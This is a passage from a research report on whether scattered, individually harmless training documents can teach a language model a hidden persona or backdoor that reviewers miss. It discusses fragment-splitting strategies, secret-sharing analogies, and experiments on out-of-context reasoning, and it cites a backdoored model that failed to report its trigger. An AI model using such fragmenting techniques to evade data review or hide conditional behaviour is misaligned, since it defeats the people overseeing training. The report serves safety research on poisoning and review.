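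For example, suppose a model praises one of three menus at the Marigold café: buns; buns and coffee; or buns, coffee and soup. Praise for the soup is a tell-tale for the longest menu, praise for the coffee is one for the middle menu, and praise for the buns is one for the shortest, because no shorter menu is possible. A learner that always guesses the shortest menu containing every item it has seen praised will eventually settle on the right one.

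Now suppose the possibilities include every finite menu and also "everything, without limit". "Everything" has no tell-tale, because any finite list of praised dishes is itself one of the finite menus. A learner will therefore never conclude "everything" if it waits for proof, and if it guesses "everything" when the menu is actually finite, no example will contradict the guess.

In work published in 1995, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns considered a helpful teacher who chooses the examples and may include negative ones. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that fits the target and no other hypothesis under consideration. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest target. The two points that Zhu and colleagues use to identify a threshold form a teaching set of size two.

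Adding one hypothesis to a class can make it much harder to teach. If a model favours exactly one of 20 cafés, a single example of it favouring the Marigold is a teaching set, and the teaching dimension is 1. If the model may also favour none of them, teaching "none" takes 20 negative examples, one for each café, and the teaching dimension rises to 20.

### When only harmless examples are allowed

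A teacher who has to get past a reviewer can use only the examples that the reviewer passes. If some rival agrees with the target on all of those, every permitted lesson that fits the target fits the rival too, and no number of examples can separate them. If instead every rival disagrees with the target on at least one permitted example, the teacher can collect one such example for each rival, and together they form a teaching set. For a finite number of hypotheses, and a learner that discards any hypothesis the examples contradict, this gives an exact condition, which may be called the rival condition:

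*Harmless examples can single out the target if and only if every rival disagrees with it on at least one harmless example.*

Suppose the reviewer rejects any document in which the model favours the Marigold, but passes documents in which it shows no preference for one of the other 19 cafés. If the model must favour exactly one café, 19 such documents, one for each of the other cafés, leave only the Marigold. The learner can then pick up the preference for the Marigold even though no document mentions it. The reviewer's rule raises the number of documents needed from 1 to 19 but does not stop the preference from being taught.

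If the model could also favour no café, the same 19 documents fit both "the Marigold" and "none". These two hypotheses differ only on the example about the Marigold, which the reviewer rejects, so teaching the target then requires a revealing document. For a real assistant, "none" would usually be the most probable hypothesis.

Harmless examples have more difficulty singling out a target when all of them are positive. If the reviewer rejects praise for the Marigold's soup, the middle and longest menus become indistinguishable, because both then allow praise only for buns and coffee. Angluin's condition applies to what remains of each set after the reviewer removes the rejected examples.

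A theorem of Narayanan and Shmatikov has the same weak point, because its proof requires attributes chosen at random from everything true of the target, and harmless facts are not a random selection. Suppose that any record substantially different from the target's matches a randomly chosen attribute of the target with probability below q. It then matches all m randomly chosen attributes with probability below qᵐ, so the expected number of false matches among N records is below Nqᵐ. With N = 1,000,000 and q = 1/4, 14 attributes bring this number below 0.01. But if the teacher supplies only harmless attributes, a rival that shares all of the target's harmless attributes will match every one, however many there are.

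A target that fails the rival condition can still be identified if the learner's prior odds favor it. If the target and a rival make every harmless document equally probable, the documents don't change the odds between them, so a target that started out more probable stays more probable. Identification certainly fails when some rival starts out at least as probable as the target and makes every harmless document at least as probable as the target does.

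Weak evidence can add up for a learner, as it did with the favourable café reviews. If each permitted document provides 0.01 bits of evidence, it takes about 960 documents to overcome a rival's three-bit head start and reach odds of 99 to 1. That is very few for a pretraining corpus, if the documents are independent and the learner can pick up differences that small.

### Where a learner differs from a register

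Re-identification works with a closed list of people. Bettini and colleagues explicitly assume that the outside information covers everyone who has the attributes in question, so each added attribute can only shrink the set of people who fit. A language model has no such list. Documents about Satie also fit a fictional composer modelled on him, a nameless Parisian eccentric, or "Satie in texts like these, and an ordinary assistant everywhere else". The last of these would be a serious problem for anyone trying to produce a lasting disposition. Because such alternatives are unlimited, elimination never finishes, and the choice among those that remain depends on the learner's prior.

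Lermen and colleagues examined an intermediate case, in which the list is fixed but the person may not be on it. Let π be the share of profiles that have a match. Among these, let a be the rate of right answers and b the rate of wrong ones, and let c be the rate at which the system names someone for a profile that has no match. The share of answers that are right is then

πa / (πa + πb + (1 − π)c).

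As π falls, the last term comes to dominate. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their system would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. That requires c to be at most about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 profiles without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on those, c could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of its answers would be right. A learner starts in a similar position, because nearly all ordinary training documents share no hidden target.

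Someone who re-identifies a record also knows that all its facts concern one person. Ten training documents could be about ten different people, so a model needs further evidence to link them. In an experiment where a model infers the identity of an unnamed city, every document uses the same code for the city. Documents without such a code need some other link, such as a shared name or the fact that the assistant is always the speaker. The agent that identified Hacker News users was also given a summary of each person, whereas a model in training must combine facts from documents that never appear together.

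The attacker has one advantage because a disposition doesn't require a unique match. The facts only have to exclude candidates that would behave differently. Narayanan and Shmatikov similarly count it as success if their program finds any record sufficiently similar to the target's, since that record already reveals what the target is like. The 244 people who fit ten correlated facts may all be mild-mannered pianists who dislike opera. If the attacker wants to teach that manner, the learner doesn't need to choose among them.

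A model could infer whom its training documents describe and still answer in its usual voice, just as a scholar can work out that Satie wrote an unsigned letter without taking up his habits. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model adopts the persona it has identified, because counting bits of identifying information can't settle that.

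## Secret sharing as a model, and where it fails

Each fact used to re-identify a person narrows the set of candidates a little. In secret sharing, by contrast, cryptographers split a secret into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing individually but recover the whole secret when enough of them are combined. If training documents could work like shares, a reviewer who judged them one at a time could not detect what they teach together.

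### Splitting a number

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's (k, n) threshold scheme instead uses arithmetic to turn a secret into n shares. Any k shares are enough to recover the secret, while any k − 1 leave every possible secret equally likely.

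For k = 2 the scheme needs only a straight line. The dealer makes the secret the height of the line at x = 0, picks the slope at random, and hands out the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 as shares. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so every number lies between 0 and 10. If the secret is 5 and the slope is 3, the line is 5 + 3x and the shares are 8, 0 (from 11) and 3 (from 14).

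Someone who holds only the first share knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8 modulo 11. A secret of 0 would need a slope of 8, a secret of 1 a slope of 7, and so on up to a secret of 10, which would need a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches a different slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share leaves all eleven secrets equally likely. The second share shows that the height changes from 8 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2, so the slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. Any other two shares give the same answer. For larger k, Shamir uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

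The secret stays fully hidden only if the dealer allows a slope of 0, even though a flat line puts the secret itself on every share. If the dealer ruled that slope out, anyone with a share of 8 would know that the secret isn't 8. To recover the secret, the holders must also know which x each share belongs to. If they have an 8 and a 0 but don't know the positions, six different secrets fit.

G. R. Blakley published another threshold scheme in the same year. As TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions* explains, the secret is one coordinate of a point, and each share is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent passing through that point. Enough shares together intersect only at that point, which reveals the secret.

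The two taxi receipts determine a tariff in the same way that two points determine Shamir's line, but the receipts use ordinary numbers, so even one of them reveals something about the tariff. If the rate per kilometre isn't negative, a fare of 5 euros for 1 kilometre shows that the fixed charge is at most 5 euros.

### Who can combine shares, and what everyone else learns

In a threshold scheme, only the number of shares matters, not who holds them. In 1987 Ito, Saito and Nishizeki introduced schemes for more general rules. For example, a café's safe might open for the owner together with either of two managers, but not for the two managers without the owner. The list of groups that can recover the secret is called the access structure. It must be monotone, meaning that a group that can recover the secret can still do so when more people join.

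In a ramp scheme, a group too small to recover the secret may still learn something about it. The line 5 + 3x becomes a ramp scheme if the secret is the pair (5, 3) instead of the 5 alone. One share narrows the 121 possible pairs to 11, and a second share leaves only one. The taxi tariff works the same way, since quoting fares requires both the fixed charge and the rate.

*Weakly-Private Secret Sharing Schemes* (Beimel and Franklin) studies a different relaxation, in which an incomplete group can never rule out any secret but may find some more probable than others. In its simplest example, one of two people, chosen at random, receives the secret and the other receives a random string. Each also gets a 0 or a 1, and the two digits match if the first person has the secret and differ if the second does. They can tell which string is the secret only by comparing digits. But if there are eleven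 possible secrets, the string each person holds is correct with probability 6/11, or about 55%, compared with 9% for a blind guess.

We can call a share leaky if it shifts the odds at all. The shift can be as large as in this example or far too small to notice.

### The analogy, premise by premise

An attacker who wants to treat training documents as shares has to assume the following:

| Secret sharing | Training on fragments |
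|---|---|
| A dealer who knows the secret makes the shares | An attacker who knows the target writes or selects the documents |
| The holders combine shares by an agreed method | The learner generalises from the documents |
| Enough shares always recover the secret | Enough fragments produce the disposition |
| Too few shares give no information | Each fragment gives a reviewer no information |

The first row can be made to work, because shares are only numbers and ordinary prose is full of numbers. One document might report that the café at 1 Harbour Street sold 8 buns on Tuesday, another that the café at number 2 sold none, and a third that the café at number 3 sold 3. These sales figures are the three shares of the secret 5, and the street numbers give their positions. No sensible reviewer would reject any of the three documents.

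Even setting aside how models generalise, the third row is doubtful because training is not monotone. Further documents can undo what earlier ones taught, as when continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Even an attacker who plants enough fragments therefore depends on what else is in the training set. On the other hand, a secret has to be recovered exactly, whereas a persona close to the intended one may be all the attacker wanted.

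The other two rows fail more seriously.

### Nobody chose the method of reconstruction

The holders of Shamir's shares recover the secret because they know the rule. Nothing in the reports of bun sales on Harbour Street would lead a model to do arithmetic modulo 11. If it fits an ordinary straight line to the three figures, it will estimate sales of about 8.7 buns at number 0, but the secret is 5. The attacker could add a document that explains the rule, but a reviewer would recognise that document much more easily than a report about buns.

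An attacker therefore has to use whatever method of combining documents the learner already has, and nobody can write that method down. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes how far theory is from doing so. Neural networks can represent some functions perfectly but cannot learn them in any reasonable time by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Yet networks learn most practical tasks well, so those tasks must have some property that the unlearnable functions lack. The paper treats the nature of that property as an open question. It studies the question in a simplified class of models, chosen because the simplified models in common use either contain no such hard functions or cannot compute them efficiently.

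This ignorance hampers both attackers and reviewers. An attacker cannot calculate how many fragments are enough, though they can train a similar model and test it. A reviewer cannot prove that the documents already admitted are too few to teach the disposition. Shamir's proof settles both questions for a threshold scheme, because any k shares recover the secret and k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

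### A perfect share gives gradient training nothing to follow

In gradient training, each document or small batch of documents nudges the model's parameters, and a disposition grows when many of these nudges point roughly the same way. The share at x = 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, whatever the secret is. Averaged over the dealer's random slopes, the nudge from a document containing that share is therefore the same for a secret of 5 as for a secret of 6. Training on any number of first shares, each from a fresh split of the same secret, would not push the model towards that secret.

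A model could still memorise separate shares and add them together later, but this requires a suitable prompt and a known rule for combining them. A disposition is supposed to appear across many situations without either.

Theorists have studied a closely related problem, the learning of parities. Suppose an assistant recommends tea or coffee after reading a list of yes-or-no facts about the customer's morning. Only three facts matter, namely whether it is raining, the scones are fresh and the customer has a dog. The assistant recommends tea if an odd number of the three are true. If the facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false, knowing only one or two of the three doesn't help predict the recommendation. The three facts therefore behave like perfect shares, and the learner has to find them among the irrelevant facts on the list.

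Kearns proved in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998) that one broad class of learners cannot learn parities efficiently. A learner in the statistical-query model sees no individual examples, only estimates, within a stated margin of error, of how often some property holds, such as "it is raining and the answer is tea". For parities over subsets of n facts, the true answer to any one query hardly depends on which subset is correct. Its variance across all possible parities is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². With 100 facts, that is a standard deviation below 10⁻¹⁵. If the permitted error is one in a million, the same reply is valid for nearly every parity, so a feasible number of queries leaves most parities still possible. The proof does not rely on any unproven assumption about what computers can do.

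The examples still contain the information, but taking averages destroys it. Each example is an equation modulo 2, and a program that processes them individually can find the subset by solving slightly more than n equations, provided that the answers contain no errors.

Gradient descent also works largely from averages, so it should struggle in the same way. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, measured how much it struggles when only a few facts matter. They trained eighteen kinds of small network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 facts out of 10, 20 or 30. At a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Three kinds, including a simplified transformer (the design behind language models), needed batches of at least 16 examples to do so. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, and the power rose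 with k, the number of facts that mattered. This is close to the slowest growth that the statistical-query limit allows.

The networks learned gradually rather than guessing until they got lucky. In a million runs of one setup, none succeeded unusually early. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of a run and then rose suddenly, but the weights on the relevant facts had been growing all along. Barak and colleagues traced this growth to a faint signal in the gradient. An ordinary artificial neuron responds to a weighted total of its inputs, and this response correlates slightly with parities, more strongly with short ones than with long ones. This makes the gradient a little larger for the relevant facts.

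In the case they analysed, detecting the difference takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples, where k of the n facts are relevant. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 27,000 examples for 4 relevant facts out of 30, a billion for 4 out of 1,000, and 10²¹ for 8 out of 1,000, which is far beyond any training run. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that the number of steps a broad class of networks needs grows at this rate, but they have proved it only under specific assumptions.

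The difficulty disappears when the model also sees the intermediate results of the calculation, each of which combines two earlier values. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a single training update can then teach a transformer every step at once. In the café example, an intermediate result would be a note on whether exactly one of "raining" and "fresh scones" was true. Such notes would make learning much easier, but each would also reveal two of the three hidden facts to anyone who read it.

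### What the parity results prove about language models

Gradient training provably has no general ability to find combinations whose parts carry no signal, so an attacker cannot split an arbitrary target into such parts and expect training to reassemble it. This limit is narrower than it first appears.

The statistical-query limit applies fully only when training depends on averages. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that this depends on the batch size and on how precisely gradients are calculated. If gradients are accurate to one part in a thousand, batches of several million examples or more keep training within the limit. At the same precision, with fewer than 125 examples per batch, gradient descent can in principle imitate any method that learns from individual examples, including solving equations. But the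 proof relies on a specially built network, and nothing suggests that an ordinary language model would turn into one.

The theorems also assume that the facts are independent coin tosses and that the learner starts out knowing nothing about the answer, and neither assumption fits a pretrained model learning from real text. Related facts tend to occur together in real text, and Barak and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned parities efficiently when the relevant facts did so. They call their own setting "heavily-idealized". A pretrained language model also already knows what rain and scones are and can often do modular arithmetic when asked, and researchers have given GPT models a small parity task to see how much such knowledge helps. Furman and colleagues call the worst-case results "clearly unrealistic" as a description of deep learning in practice.

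The parity problem also differs from the question about documents. Every example in a parity problem contains all the facts and the answer, with the signal hidden among the facts, whereas fragments divide the evidence between documents. The parity results carry over only to the extent that both problems deprive the learner of any signal it could pick up from one example at a time. Two data sets that change a model only when it trains on both would be a more direct test.

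Errors make perfect splitting even less practical. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, shows that if each answer is wrong with probability η, a conclusion that depends on s answers together is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ. With one answer in ten wrong, a conclusion from ten answers is right only 55% of the time, and a conclusion from fifty is almost no better than a coin toss. Errors do much less damage to weak hints that each point towards the target. The same error rate weakens each hint by a fifth, however many there are, and a few more documents make up the loss. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns some noisy parities beyond the reach of statistical queries, but it works by searching for examples that cancel one another out, and language models are not trained that way.

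### Leaky shares and a reviewer who adds them up

Fragments that work on a language model are therefore probably leaky shares, like the favourable reviews of the Marigold café, each of which multiplied the odds of a promotion by 1.1.

Leakage helps only a reviewer who combines evidence across documents. A perfect share would give that reviewer no evidence, but it would also contribute nothing to the model's disposition. As an attacker makes each fragment less revealing, the model also has less to learn from. Blum and colleagues note that estimating a frequency to within a margin τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so both the reviewer and a learner that works from averages need about four times as many documents to detect a hint half as strong.

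Keeping totals for many properties takes relatively few documents. Suppose a reviewer knows how often certain properties, such as praise for a particular café, occur in ordinary documents, and wants to measure their frequency in a new collection to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. By a standard bound, about 26,000 documents are enough for one property. About 96,000 are enough for a million properties at once, because the same documents can be used for all of them and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of properties.

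The reviewer may not need the laborious step of comparing documents with one another either. Blum and colleagues proved that letting a statistical-query learner ask about groups of up to roughly log n examples at a time does not expand the kinds of function it can learn to predict better than chance. Their theorem is about labelled examples drawn independently from a known source, so for a web corpus it only suggests that totals over single documents would capture much of what an averaging learner could use.

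The reviewer's main disadvantage is having to decide in advance what to count. The learner's parameters respond to every regularity in the text, including ones nobody has thought to list. For example, a reviewer who counts mentions of cafés will miss a persona conveyed by sentence rhythm.

Even when a total looks suspicious, no single document is responsible, so the reviewer can only thin out the collection. If a secret needed 100 perfect shares, deleting one would protect it completely. But deleting half of 100 leaky reviews only halves the evidence for the Marigold, from 13.8 bits to 6.9, and there is no threshold below which the remaining reviews are certain to be harmless.

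## What language models can infer from scattered documents

In theory, a learner that averages over many documents could combine weak hints to infer something no single document reveals. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models do this. Models can pool thousands of small observations into one conclusion, but they often fail when the conclusion depends on linking two facts learned from different documents.

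### A hidden value and its traces

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate inductive out-of-context reasoning. The reasoning is inductive because the model generalises from many observations seen in training, and out-of-context because none of them is in the prompt when it answers. Earlier experiments had trained models on documents that stated the relevant facts outright.

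The definition of inductive out-of-context reasoning starts with a hidden value z, such as the identity of a city. One process, φ_T, generates training documents d₁, …, dₙ that depend on z. Another, φ_E, generates test questions that also depend on z but look quite different from the documents and require knowledge from pretraining. The questions must be impossible to answer well without learning z. A model has done this kind of reasoning if it trains on the documents and then answers the questions well with none of the documents in its prompt.

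In this report's terms, z is the target and the documents are fragments. But z can be a fact instead of a disposition, and the definition doesn't include a reviewer, so we have to check task by task how much each document reveals.

### An unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) random codes such as "City 50337". Each training document stated the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another city. The researchers paired each coded city only with known cities at least 2,000 km away. They added up to 200 km of random error to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km. Using 500 known cities, two kinds of question and five phrasings produced 5,000 documents per code. Comparisons among the coded cities raised this to 5,045 per code, or 25,225 in all.

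One of these documents reveals little on its own. If City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, give or take 250 km for error and rounding, it lies in a ring that covers about 1.8% of the Earth's surface and includes both London and Paris. A few more distances from other parts of the world narrow the location to a small area, but a reviewer who judges each document alone never combines them.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with different codes and wordings. The models' distance estimates for faraway cities that were not in the training set were off by 283 km on average. The models correctly named the city a code stood for 56% of the time. No training document mentioned food, but when the models were asked to pick a common local food from five options, they assigned 57% probability to the right answer, compared with 20% for random guessing. The wrong options came from neighbouring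 countries.

Every document carried the same system prompt, which said that a GPS company encodes cities around the world with unique IDs and that the assistant has access to their real names. The prompt helped the models in an important way by establishing that the code stood for a real city, which ruled out most of the alternatives that a learner without a list of candidates would have to consider. Documents containing fragments of a hidden persona could not include a similar note saying that they all describe one character, because a reviewer would notice it.

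The choice of cities also helped. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the researchers supplied distances to nearby cities in Turkey. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, so a perfect reasoner could have ruled out Istanbul from a few well-placed distances, but the model's prior for the more famous city outweighed that evidence. The model could also tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues picked five very well-known cities for this reason, so the 56% success rate is for targets the model already favoured.

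### Coins, functions and parities

The coin task most resembles the favourable reviews of the Marigold café. Each document reported one flip of one of four named coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The unfair coins had a bias of 0.7 in half of the training runs and 0.8 in the other half. A single head is only 1.14 times as likely from a 0.8 coin as from a 0.7 coin. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

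When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model assigned a higher probability to 0.8. But models trained on the 0.8 coin assigned it a higher probability than the others did, and this difference let the researchers correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models had therefore learned from very faint evidence, although a user who asked the question would usually have got the same answer from all of them. They also overestimated the bias, predicting heads with a probability above 90% after training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

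In the functions task, models saw single inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, each named by six random letters. One document might show that a function turns 19 into 6, which could mean that it subtracts 13 or that it divides by 3 and rounds down. After training on 96,000 documents, GPT-3.5 could write correct Python definitions for many of the functions and work backwards from output to input. It could do this even for functions such as x + 883, which are probably uncommon in pretraining text.

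Success was hard to predict, however. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The researchers could not explain the difference. An attacker who had tested one target would therefore know little about whether a very similar one would work.

A fourth task removed the names, so each document showed three inputs and outputs of one of two functions with no label connecting it to the other documents. GPT-3.5 learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly. It did poorly at picking the two functions from a list of five, though better than the baseline. This task is a more realistic test for hidden dispositions, since ordinary documents seldom share a code word. The result also shows that a model can acquire a pattern of behaviour without being able to describe it well.

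In the parity task, eight variables had random five-letter names, and half had the value 1 and half had the value 0. Each of the 32,000 documents stated whether the sum of four, five or six of the variables was odd or even. GPT-3.5 then assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of a variable when asked for it directly.

This result is consistent with the proofs that gradient training struggles with large parity problems, because eight variables have only 256 possible sets of values. The documents also revealed more than they appear to. The researchers drew the variables with replacement, so the same one could appear twice in a sum and cancel out. About 18% of the five-variable sums reduce to a single variable this way. If the three lengths were equally common, cancelling repeated variables would reveal one variable's value in roughly 1,900 documents.

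Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the documents directly into GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in writing. On every task it did worse than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on cities, coins and parities. Asking a model for an immediate answer about what a set of documents implies is therefore a poor way to find out what training on them would teach. A reviewer today would get a much better test by letting a stronger model work through the distances step by step.

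On the four tasks where the researchers compared them, GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5. Its error on distant cities was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 inferred more even though it predicted the training data no better. Both models are now several generations old, and comparing two closed models could not separate the effect of size from other differences. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the day were unlikely to show this ability in safety-relevant settings, which would require much more complex reasoning.

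### Two facts from two documents

In all of these tasks, many documents give evidence about the same hidden value. Two-hop reasoning instead links two facts. If one document says Russ is married to Hay and another says Hay was born in a town called Showing, a reader can conclude that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. Researchers call Hay, who appears in both facts, the bridge.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 such chains and used them to fine-tune four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training data included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the individual facts, in separate documents.

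The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They answered the new combined questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the right town was no more probable than a town taken from a different question. It didn't help to store the first fact in earlier layers of the network than the second, or to add a training signal that rewarded the model for working out the link between the two facts.

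Models could combine two facts without written reasoning when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Putting both facts in one document doesn't help someone evade review, though, because the reviewer also sees them together.

The other change was to use a fact that the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that each mentioned a real thing, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, or when it was released. Without writing out its reasoning, the model was right about 20% of the time. When asked only the second half of the question, such as who created Scala, it was right only 65% of the time, so it succeeded on roughly a third of the questions that it knew enough to answer.

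Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce the word "Hay", whereas answering a further question about Russ's spouse requires an internal representation of Hay that the model can use to look up other facts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found good evidence for this in a related setting, where fine-tuning replaced a known fact with a new one. Suppose a model learns that someone is now a citizen of Japan and is then asked who heads the state of that person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal state for "that person's country" stayed about as far from the state for "Japan" as it was before training. Replacing it with the state the model has when it reads "Japan" raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, depending on how the fact had been taught.

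Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the two states together. The model answered 71% of such questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54% for the same chains with its original facts. Someone who only supplies documents cannot change the training objective, and adding practice questions to the training text did not help with these questions. But a developer might adopt such a method simply to make models better at using new facts, and a model could then combine fragments that were harmless under the old method.

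The network's design also matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial corpus in which some bridges never appeared in any two-hop example. A standard transformer answered almost no questions about those bridges. The researchers then designed looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once, and made them pass the bridge back to the start as if it were a word. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only on answers, but when they were trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

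### Longer chains in larger models

Models pretrained on ordinary text are late to develop the ability to combine separate facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. In one test, the prompt listed three people's birth years and then, for three more people, named someone on that list who shared their birth year. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models didn't have to recall any from training. A random guess is right a third of the time, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill.

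Larger models have learned to combine facts without writing out the steps, at least when they know the facts well. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right when each question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which apparently gave it more room to compute. Without the count, its scores were 46% and 18%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

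By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had gone further. One question in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) asked models to count the letters in the last name of the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, and to answer with the chemical element that has that atomic number. Astra was right every time, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 30% of the time. When the question replaced Belgrade's name with "the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube", Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops and Sol two or three. The test was informal and used only 24 prompts, but the gap between the two models is large. Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design is responsible, because it gives the model several chances to look up a fact.

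Broader measurements had shown slower progress until then. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. The best model could answer about half of the questions that take a person three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every year. Subramani reports early indications that Astra's time horizon is 30 minutes.

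None of these frontier tests used facts learned from separate fine-tuning documents. A model that chains five familiar facts may still fail to chain two invented ones, because the obstacle Shi found is in how training stores the new fact. Models can also fail to chain familiar facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models combined the remaining facts 80% of the time when the link between them was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

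### One direction for many behaviours

Models could pool evidence about a city years before they could link two facts, even though pooling looks much harder. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain this by arguing that fine-tuning often does little more than add a steering vector to the model's activations. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes text. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length, added to the activations to push the model towards a concept such as caution.

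They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, the method that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. In one task, the model learned to choose the safe option in a series of invented situations, or in other runs the risky one, without any label saying which was which. It could afterwards describe its own attitude to risk. If h is the layer's normal output for some text x, the add-on changes it to approximately

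h + c(x)·v,

where v is always the same direction and only the amount c(x) depends on the text. Wang and colleagues found this by comparing what the add-on contributed on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The contributions lay almost exactly along one line.

The direction extracted from the LoRA add-on for safe behaviour was partly readable. The ten tokens closest to it included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduction" in several languages, but also the unrelated "clarinet". The researchers then trained a fixed vector in place of the add-on, and it worked at least as well as LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the code name.

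This account explains why the model's conclusions spread so far beyond the training data. Gemma already had a concept of caution that many of its internal processes used, so a push towards caution affected both its choices and its descriptions of itself. The account also fits gradient training, which adds up many slight pushes towards caution even if no document mentions the word. With a chain of invented facts, training has no existing concept to push towards, because nothing in the model yet corresponds to "the birthplace of Russ's spouse".

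The account has limits. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer instead of just one, Gemma learned almost nothing it could use in the new city and function questions. The same documents can therefore teach a conclusion under one training method but not under another that looks more powerful. The vectors trained without an add-on also differed considerably between training runs. They had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the code that stands for London. An auditor who checked a finished model for one known direction could easily miss the one that training had produced.

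Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks when a trigger was present and avoid them otherwise, then tested whether it would report that it had a backdoor. Whether trained with LoRA or a single vector, the model almost always chose correctly on new examples like those in training. But when asked about the backdoor, it did worse than the untrained model. Earlier researchers had obtained better results on the same task with other models.

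Surprisingly, a fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector makes the model pay attention to the trigger, and that the trigger then pushes the model towards risk. The model's failure to report the backdoor should not reassure a reviewer much, since an attacker only needs the model to behave in a certain way. But the failure does mean that the model learned the condition as a habit in familiar situations, without the wider understanding it had shown for risk in general. Training tends to favour broad tendencies over conditional ones.

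### Recognising a character from its behaviour

A model can also use facts from its training data to infer what explains a new observation. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described each chatbot in 300 questions and answers but included no examples of its responses.

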